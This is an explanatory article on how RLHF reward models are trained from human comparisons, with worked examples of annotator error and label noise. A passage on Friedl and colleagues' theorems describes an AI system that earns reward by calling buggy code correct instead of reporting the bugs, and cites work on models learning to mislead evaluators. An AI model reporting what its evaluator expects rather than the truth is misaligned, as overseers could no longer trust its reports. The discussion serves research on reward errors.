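# Reward models trained on human preferences, and the errors they take from annotators

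## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Anthropic used it in its early work on Claude. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and the reward model learns it from judgements that contain mistakes.

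### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase its reward, a number assigned to each thing it does. In a video game, the reward can be the points. For most useful tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

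Text has the same problem. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE scores with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE scored the annotators' preferred summary higher about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the researchers' starting model. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

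People can also write good answers for the model to imitate, and RLHF normally starts this way. This helps, but imitation treats all departures from the human text alike. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. Good demonstrations are also hard to produce. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although they had no formula for a backflip and nobody could demonstrate one in the robot's body.

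Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs instead of giving absolute scores because they found that people gave comparisons more easily in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. They also explain that a model has to take over from the human at some point, because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive.

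### From base model to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that produced InstructGPT, and later work mostly uses variations of it. The team started with GPT-3, a base model, which means it was trained only to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Annotators wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model follows instructions passably, and people then compare the answers it generates.

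For each of about 33,000 further prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair gives one preference label, a record of which answer the annotator ranked higher.

To build the reward model, the team took a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The altered network takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The team then trained it on the preference labels so that it would give higher scores to the answers annotators preferred.

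The last stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop for 256,000 answers on about 31,000 prompts, and no person judged any of those answers during this training. Annotators preferred answers from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

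Developers can then repeat the process, collecting comparisons between the new policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Lambert stresses that the answers people compare should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style and the reward model should be trained on the style it will score.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

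A preference label holds very little information: this answer won, that one lost. The step from there to a score goes through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

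The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.4 and answer B a score of 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. The predicted share is 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for 2, and 95% for 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

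Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the total is the average over all pairs. In the example, if the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. In the first case training widens the gap a little. In the second it narrows the gap, and it pulls nearly three times as hard, because the model had bet on the other answer.

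Suppose 100 annotators label this pair and 73 choose A. During training, each label for A widens the gap between the two scores a little, and each label for B narrows it by more. These effects balance when the gap is about 1. The gap therefore estimates how often people would pick A, not how much better A is. An answer with a small advantage that leads everyone to pick it gets a larger lead than an answer that is much better in a way only half the annotators notice. If every label on a pair goes to A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only other pairs and the limits of training stop the gap from widening. Most developers never get 100 labels on a pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, so their reward model had to estimate these percentages from many similar pairs.

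The formula uses only differences in score, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the scores would fit the labels equally well if every answer to one prompt gained 10 points and every answer to another lost 5. Scores of 3 for a proof and 1 for a poem therefore don't show which is the better piece of work. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. The logistic function fixes the size of a point, since a gap of 1 always means a predicted 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer.

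### Where the labels come from

Human preference data often comes from a small number of people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates on how closely they matched the researchers in flagging sensitive passages and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. In Anthropic's early study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

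The amount of instruction annotators receive varies widely. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences per task. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators on a shared set of examples and had them write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. Ouyang and colleagues wrote pages of instructions on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. Their annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the reward model's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished policy.

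The time each comparison takes depends heavily on what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched video clips one or two seconds long and answered in three to five seconds. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labelling for about 65,000 summary comparisons, or minutes apiece. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. A fixed fee gives workers a reason to hurry. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.45 for 20 two-way choices, about 7 cents each. The choices were about buying and selling, so the figure is only a rough guide to pay for judging chatbot answers. The researchers had planned on 10 minutes, but workers took 26 on average, or 78 seconds a choice, which lowered their wage to $3.33 an hour, under half the US federal minimum.

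Big developers mostly buy labels through vendors and say little about the terms. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset from NVIDIA, Scale AI supplied the annotators and set pay by project, skill and the local cost of living. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Buyers can also pay for several people to label the same pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's follow-up, three to five people judged each pair independently. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and left the pair out of reward-model training if those three still differed widely.

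Studies differ in how they handle two answers that seem equally good. Christiano and colleagues let people mark a tie and counted it as half a vote for each clip, which draws the two scores together. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties but dropped them before training. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, has a five-point scale with "about the same" at the centre. Lambert notes that developers generally reduce the rating to a winner and a loser anyway. "Much better" and "slightly better" then count the same in the loss, and a reward model trained without ties gets no examples of two answers that deserve equal scores.

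Users can also supply comparisons. On Arena, a public website, people type a request, receive answers from two hidden models and vote. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 such votes on websites that models had built at users' request; the researchers removed ties and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. These voters know what they wanted, but they have no written standard of "better" to apply, and nobody trains them or compares their votes with another person's. Paid annotators mostly have to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have misread it. Anthropic's crowdworkers fell somewhere in between, since they were paid to judge replies in their own conversations. Chat products collect similar votes by occasionally showing a user two answers. According to Lambert, some developers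 train on these votes and others use them only to compare models.

### Two ways of using the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, which can drift into kinds of text that no annotator ever compared, where the score means little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy is trained to maximise r(answer) − (1/β) · log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)], where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy can drift further in pursuit of high reward. (Many papers, including those of Stiennon and Ouyang, use β for the penalty's coefficient, which is the inverse.) Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps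 the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. The other method, best-of-N selection, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues tried values from 8 to 512.

### Preference rewards in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), discusses them alongside verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and AI feedback, where another model replaces the annotator and the rest of the pipeline stays much the same. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* explains that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. AI labels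 are an alternative to human ones for such questions, and many newer teams skip human data because of the cost. Human judgement still plays an indirect part, because the AI judge's labels are, as Wang and colleagues put it, an approximation of human values, with the judge's own blind spots added. Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce preference data for the most popular models, but the mix of human and AI labels in the latest ones is not public.

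## The two proxies and the error each brings

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score for two reasons. The annotators may like bad answers of that kind, and the model has learned this preference from their labels. Or the model may have wrongly predicted that the annotators would like an answer they would have rejected. Training a larger model on more of the same labels may reduce the second error, but it won't correct a mistake that the annotators keep making.

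### Three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards, each a numerical score for an answer.

The intended target, R*, is what developers want answers to be, such as correct or useful. Developers can rarely observe it directly, so they estimate it with the best check they can afford. According to Wen and colleagues, this check usually requires experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training or testing.

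The human-level proxy, R-human, is the judgement that annotators give under real working conditions, where usually one person judges with limited time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such judgements as ground truth, like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because annotators' judgements depend on instructions, culture and time pressure. For example, an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

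The model-level proxy, R-train, is the score that training uses in place of the annotators' judgement. In most RLHF this is the reward model's output.

Wen and colleagues' programming task has all three. Problems have an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. R* is 1 if a program passes all of its problem's tests and 0 otherwise. R-human is the judgement of computer science and engineering students, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they built R-train by hand. Evaluators in a pilot had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so R-train is 1 if a program passes the two simplest tests in the set.

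The students misjudged 31% of the programs written by the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. On a second task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though they earned $3 for a correct decision and only $1.50 for an incorrect one. These people judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The researchers also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the error rates would be lower on easy questions.

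### Splitting the error

Many accounts of reward errors measure only the total error. Wang and colleagues, for example, define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward. This doesn't show how much of the error was already in the human judgements.

To separate the parts, all three rewards need a common scale. Raw scores won't do, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and annotators don't produce scores at all. Preference probabilities work better. For one prompt and two answers, A and B, let P-train be the reward model's predicted chance that an annotator picks A, and P-human the share of annotators who do pick A under working conditions. P* is the corresponding figure for the intended target. If A is correct and B is wrong, P* is 1. For a question of degree, P* could be the share of untimed experts who would choose A. Then

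P-train − P* = (P-train − P-human) + (P-human − P*)

The first bracket is the model-level error and the second is the human-level error. The equation holds for any three numbers, since P-human cancels out.

Suppose the answers are two explanations of a medical result. If they had all the time they wanted, 40% of specialists would choose A. But 60% of annotators working at normal speed choose it, and the reward model predicts 70%. The total error is 30 percentage points, of which 20 come from the annotators and 10 from the model.

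If the model predicts 0.5 instead of 0.7, the total error falls to 0.1, even though the model agrees with fewer of the annotators' labels. At 0.7 it ranks A first and matches 60 of 100 labels, while at 0.5 it scores the two answers equally and would match 50 on average if a coin flip broke the tie. The table continues the example with the human-level error fixed at 0.2.

| Reward model's prediction for A | Model-level error | Total error | Labels matched, out of 100 |
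|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 40 |

The model that predicts 0.4 agrees exactly with the specialists but scores worst on the annotators' labels. Further training on those labels would pull its prediction from 0.4 towards the annotators' share of 0.6, and the total error would rise from 0 to 0.2.

In the bottom row, two errors of 0.2 cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that either part is small. Errors can also cancel across a dataset if annotators overrate A on one pair and underrate it on the next, leaving an average error near zero. Squaring the errors before averaging prevents this. If m is the model-level error and h the human-level error, the squared total is m² + h² + 2mh. With the model at 0.7, this is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The last term is positive because the model exaggerates the annotators'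 mistake. With the model at 0.5, that term is −0.04 and the squared total is 0.01.

### What agreement with human labels can show

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels held out of its training data, counting how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this measure, ranking accuracy, the primary metric for reward models in RLHF. The paper formally defines a model as accurate on a pair if it gives the higher score to the answer with the higher true reward. In practice, developers substitute human labels for the true reward, so they can calculate accuracy without knowing the true reward. The paper gives this as a main reason for the metric's popularity.

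The substitution removes P* from the calculation. Held-out accuracy compares the model with the annotators, so it can reveal only model-level error, and it measures that error coarsely. In the medical example, predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 would all match 60 labels. The held-out pairs also usually resemble the training pairs. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-aligned policy, and a model that predicts annotators well on ordinary answers may fail on the unusual ones that a policy later produces.

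Wen and colleagues' programming task shows how comparing rewards with human judgement can favour the worse one. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated at only 0.49. A developer who chose the reward that agreed more with people would pick the one that ignores most of the tests.

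Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, scored a set of reward models against both kinds of standard. For human preference they used 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena. For correctness they used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same language model. Guessing would score 50% on either. Some of the results appear in a post by the same team, Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*:

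| Reward model | Matches human vote (hard prompts) | Picks correct answer (average of five benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |

NaiveVerbosityModel is a baseline that prefers the longer answer. On human votes, it did slightly better than two trained reward models, one of which has 340 billion parameters. It did worse than chance on correctness, and chose the correct program on only 31% of the coding questions. The three models in the lower rows are within a point of each other in the first column and up to 18 points apart in the second.

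Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the human-level error, because the votes and the correctness tests cover different prompts and answers, and a vote may reflect clarity or tone as well as correctness. Isolating that error requires all three judgements on the same pair of answers, which few datasets contain.

Held-out accuracy can still help a developer predict whether people will like the trained policy. Frick and colleagues took nine reward models, trained a copy of the same small language model with each, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted how well its policy would do there better than the correctness scores did. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". But the experiment also used human votes to judge the policies, so it doesn't show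 that held-out accuracy predicts correctness.

### A perfect copy and perfect annotators

Suppose a reward model reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly, on every possible pair. Its model-level error is zero and its held-out accuracy is as high as the labels allow, but it also makes every mistake the annotators make. If they approve programs that fail on very large inputs, the model rewards those programs too. Doubling its size or adding a million labels from the same people under the same conditions would not correct these mistakes. To improve the model, researchers would have to change the judgements, for example by giving annotators more time or better tools for checking.

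In the second case the annotators are never wrong, but the reward model is weak, perhaps because it has seen few examples or lacks the capacity to follow a long proof. The human-level error is zero, so all the error comes from the model. The model might learn to favour long answers, even though no annotator cares about length, because the correct answers in its training data happened to be longer. More varied labels would help, and a stronger model might too. Held-out accuracy also becomes a test against the real target, because P-human and P* are the same for these annotators.

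Real reward models have both kinds of error. A developer can conclude from a low accuracy score that the model and the labels disagree, but not which of them is closer to the target.

### The honest evaluator who cannot see the answer

Human-level error can occur even when annotators are careful and unbiased. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an evaluator who always gives an honest best guess but may be unable to observe the fact in question. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, but some of the code contains failures too subtle for the engineer to detect.

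Suppose 100 programs pass every check the engineer can run. Ninety work, and ten have a hidden bug. The best guess for each program is "correct", so the engineer approves all 100 and is wrong about ten. Effort and honesty won't reduce that number, because nothing the engineer can see distinguishes the ten from the rest. Likewise, if an annotator compares a working program with a buggy one and both pass the annotator's checks, the bug can't influence the choice, and something else, perhaps the layout of the code, will decide it.

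Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system trained on such feedback. The system answers questions about the code and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the engineer's best guess. If it can find the ten bugs, it earns the reward by calling those programs correct and loses it by reporting the bugs. The paper calls an evaluator's mistakes learnable when, given the information the system has, the answer the evaluator will most likely give differs from the answer that is most likely true. Its first main theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that reliably maximises the reward will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. The paper calls such a system an evaluation simulator. Mistakes that nobody can predict are less harmful, because the true answer can still be the best guess at what the evaluator will say.

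The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer labels only easy programs and gets them all right. A system that reports whether the code works and a system that reports what the engineer would say then earn the same reward on every training example. They differ only on harder programs that the engineer would misjudge. If the training method doesn't favour one system over another that performs equally well in training, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely it is to produce the second, worse system. It also applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone, not to methods that look inside the system.

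The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The system and its developers must describe the world with the same set of variables, and each question must be about the value of one of those variables. The first theorem also requires that the system's answer affect nothing except its reward, and that the best way of answering change when the conditions do. The theorem applies to systems that choose the best available policy under every change of conditions, which no existing model does. The proofs also assume that the evaluator reasons correctly from whatever they can observe, whereas a real engineer would misread some of the evidence. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic.

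The theorems are about a system that answers questions, whereas a reward model is trained to predict the annotators' choices. A successful reward model is therefore an evaluation simulator by design. The labels don't reflect what the annotators can't see, so a model can predict them perfectly without using that information.

### When people set the target

This analysis assumes a target separate from what annotators prefer. One could object that matters of taste or tone have no such target. If most people find one birthday poem more charming than another, it is hard to say what they could be wrong about. In such cases, P* would equal P-human, and the human-level error would disappear.

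That depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a wider community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as a "mini-legislature" that represents the public.

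The error in the same labels depends on the annotators' role. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the warmer of two replies to a complaint. If they stand in for designers who would always choose the plainer reply, P* is 0 and the human-level error is 0.6. If their choices are evidence of what the public likes, and a large representative poll puts the figure at 55%, the error is 0.05. If they have the authority to decide which reply is better, the error is zero, apart from slips such as clicking the wrong button. The way they were selected could still be unfair, but that would be a fault in the procedure rather than an error in the labels.

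Developers have not agreed on which role annotators should play. Ouyang and colleagues screened annotators for agreement with the researchers, which fits the first role. Anthropic's early team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne adds that instructions often leave annotators unsure of their role. An annotator told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view, and different annotators will guess differently.

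The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. A common check compares their labels with "gold" labels written by the designers. This suits annotators who are extending the designers' judgement, but Coyne argues that it defeats the purpose when annotators are supposed to represent the public, because it removes people whose views differ from the designers'. Checking whether annotators agree with each other is also reasonable when there is one right answer, but a representative sample of a divided public ought to disagree.

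Annotators' choices can still contain errors, even though the objection is right that no fact about the poem makes the majority mistaken. An annotator who reads two poems in thirty seconds may choose differently after reading them properly, and the person who asked for the poem may not share the annotator's taste. Researchers can measure both differences, by asking the annotator again with more time and by asking the user, but these measurements don't determine which judgement ought to be the target. Even using the considered judgement as the target assumes that the person has a preference for the task to capture, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues is true only to varying degrees.

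The human-level error is best defined where someone can check the answer without relying on an annotator's taste, as with a mathematical result or a program with thorough tests. Even then, the check covers only part of what developers want, since unit tests can miss a bug and a program that passes them all may still be hard to maintain. Where no program can check the answer, developers can use untimed expert judgement instead. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so the measured error was the difference between a hurried reading and several unhurried ones. This works as long as careful readers agree. They may not agree on humour, political balance or how blunt a reply should be, and then the size of the error depends on whom the developer consults.

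Many tasks involve both fact and taste. Annotators comparing two summaries can check whether either invents a date, but if both are accurate, the choice of which has the better emphasis depends partly on what the reader wants. A single preference label combines these judgements. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgement on each dimension and choosing the annotators' role for each. A developer could then count how often annotators miss an invented date, but would have to decide whose taste matters before calling any choice of emphasis a mistake.

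## Random error in preference labels

An annotator who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time. Tiredness, hurried reading or a misclick can lead them to pick the worse answer. Label noise is this kind of error, which has no consistent direction. If enough people label a pair, their random errors tend to cancel out, and most of the labels go to the better answer. But most pairs get only one label, so these errors enter the reward model's training data. Collecting more labels doesn't cancel errors that annotators share.

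### Fixed and varying noise

In the simplest model of noise, annotators record the opposite of their considered choice with the same probability, ε, on every pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who reads some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. On average, half of the random choices match the one a careful reading would have produced, so an annotator who chooses at random on 20% of pairs reverses about 10% of the labels.

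Random errors in real preference labels are probably more common in close comparisons. Anyone can tell a clear explanation from gibberish, but choosing between two competent explanations is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) train reward models for simulated control and driving tasks. They likewise expect few errors when two runs differ starkly and many when they look alike.

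*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, provides some evidence for this in text. Four people judged 100 pairs that already had three votes each from language models. Those votes were unanimous on 50 pairs and split on the other 50. The people agreed with each other more often on the unanimous pairs. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the models' majority on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

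In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The answers were to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a user wanted. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance. The researchers still acted on it by testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons where someone had picked a winner.

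In the Bradley–Terry model, people are more likely to pick the lower-scoring answer when the two scores are closer, so the model already accounts for some random error in the labels. The errors that cause problems are the ones the model doesn't predict, such as a careless label on an easy pair.

### How often people agree

Researchers usually can't observe label noise directly, so they measure how often two judgements of the same pair match. The table combines rates from OpenAI's and Anthropic's early projects with three newer ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large effort to clean preference data, and *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating it automatically.

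| Project | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who made the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separately hired annotators, with each other | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's summarisation work | Researchers, with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI's summarisation work | Annotators, with researchers | 77% |
| Anthropic's early study | Crowdworkers, with researchers | about 63% |
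| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | People working without AI tools, with earlier human labels | 81% on objective pairs, 76% on subjective ones |
| *TaP* | Annotators, with each other (ties allowed) | nearly 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later (ties allowed) | 68% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks and rules differ. Agreement also varies with the material within a single project. OpenAI's summarisation annotators agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time on summaries of news articles. Screening annotators doesn't guarantee higher agreement either. InstructGPT's separately hired annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened annotators did.

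### From agreement to an error rate

Two people can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each annotator picks the worse one with probability e, independently of the other. Then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two annotators err independently and at the same rate, an agreement rate of 73% implies that each errs on about 16% of pairs. At that error rate, both are right on about 70.6% of pairs and both are wrong on about 2.6%, so they agree on roughly 73%.

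This also limits the accuracy a developer can measure. A reward model that always chose the better answer would match a label only when the annotator was right, so its measured accuracy would be about 84%. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of labels from the annotators whose data they were trained on, about as often as those annotators matched each other. If the model's errors are also independent of the annotators', a score of 72.4% means it picks the worse answer on about 17% of pairs.

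OpenAI's summarisation project provides a rough check on the 16%. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version to the original 84.1% of the time. If every edit was an improvement, the second group erred on about 16% of pairs. The match is partly luck, since the 73% came from different pairs.

The calculation assumes that both judges are equally fallible. If one of them is never wrong, every disagreement is the other's error, and 73% agreement implies an error rate of 27%. The assumption makes a larger difference for Anthropic's 63% agreement: crowdworkers erred on about 24% of pairs if the researchers were equally unreliable, and on 37% if the researchers were always right.

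It also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators always get 46% of pairs right and guess at random on the other 54%. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so they still agree on 73% of pairs overall. But each annotator now errs on 27% of pairs, and even a perfect reward model would match only 73% of their labels. As long as annotators do no worse than guess on any pair, any mixture of easy and hard pairs that gives 73% agreement puts the average error between the usual figure of 16% and 27%.

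The most important assumption is that annotators make errors independently. Suppose a misleading cue causes everyone to choose the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, and errors are independent on the rest. Overall agreement of 73% then corresponds to a total error rate of about 27%, because the shared mistakes count as agreement. *TaP* reports that language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Putting 90% into the formula gives an error rate of 5%, but the models may well have learned the same mistakes from similar training text, in which case 5% is too low.

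Finally, each pair needs a right answer. If two people want different things from a reply, their disagreement isn't error, and e doesn't measure anything.

One annotator's errors can also be linked. An InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine answers produced 36 labels, one for each pair. Mistakenly ranking the best answer last would reverse eight of them.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose a careful annotator would choose answer A with probability P, and noise then reverses a fraction ε of labels. The share of labels for A consists of the choices for A that survive and the choices for B that flip:

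(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (ε = 0.2), a 90% preference appears in the labels as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. A Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap equal to the log-odds of this share, log[P/(1 − P)], so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| Careful choices for A | Recorded labels for A | Score gap without noise | Score gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
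| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | no limit | 1.39 |

The better answer keeps its lead in every row. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the distance between its share of the labels and 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most labels favor the worse answer. Below one half, enough labels will still identify the better answer, but at ε = 0.2 a close pair needs nearly three times as many as it would without noise.

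Collecting more labels doesn't restore the gap. A million labels on the 90% pair would still split 74 to 26, and the model would learn a gap of 1.05 very precisely. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't fix this either, because noise compresses large gaps more than small ones. The gap for a 99% preference is about twice the gap for a 90% preference without noise, but only about 1.3 times as large with it. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore understate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

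The compressed gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score should exceed C's by 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.40. After 20% of labels are flipped, they imply a gap of 1.05 between A and B and between B and C, but only 1.34 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three gaps. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, training produces a gap of about 0.82 between neighbours, smaller than the 1.05 implied by their labels.

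### How varying noise can reverse a ranking

The order stays the same in that example because every pair has the same flip rate. If the rate varies from pair to pair, a reward model can rank two answers wrongly even when the majority is right on every labelled pair.

Suppose annotators compare answer A with answer C, and answer B with C, but never A with B. Careful annotators would prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 80%, so A should get the higher score. But A is a dense proof that people often misread, and 30% of the labels comparing it with C are flipped, versus only 5% for B, which is easy to follow.

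| Pair | Careful preference | Flip rate | Recorded labels | Learned lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 90% | 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| B against C | 80% | 5% | 77% | 1.21 |

The reward model gives B the higher score. No annotator was biased against A, and mistakes on the proof were as likely to help a weak answer as to harm a strong one. But A was the stronger answer in its pair, so it lost more labels to these mistakes than it gained. A bad proof would benefit from them, because random labels would bring its score closer to those of the answers it was compared with. Noise that is random on each pair can therefore consistently pull the scores of hard-to-judge answers towards the middle.

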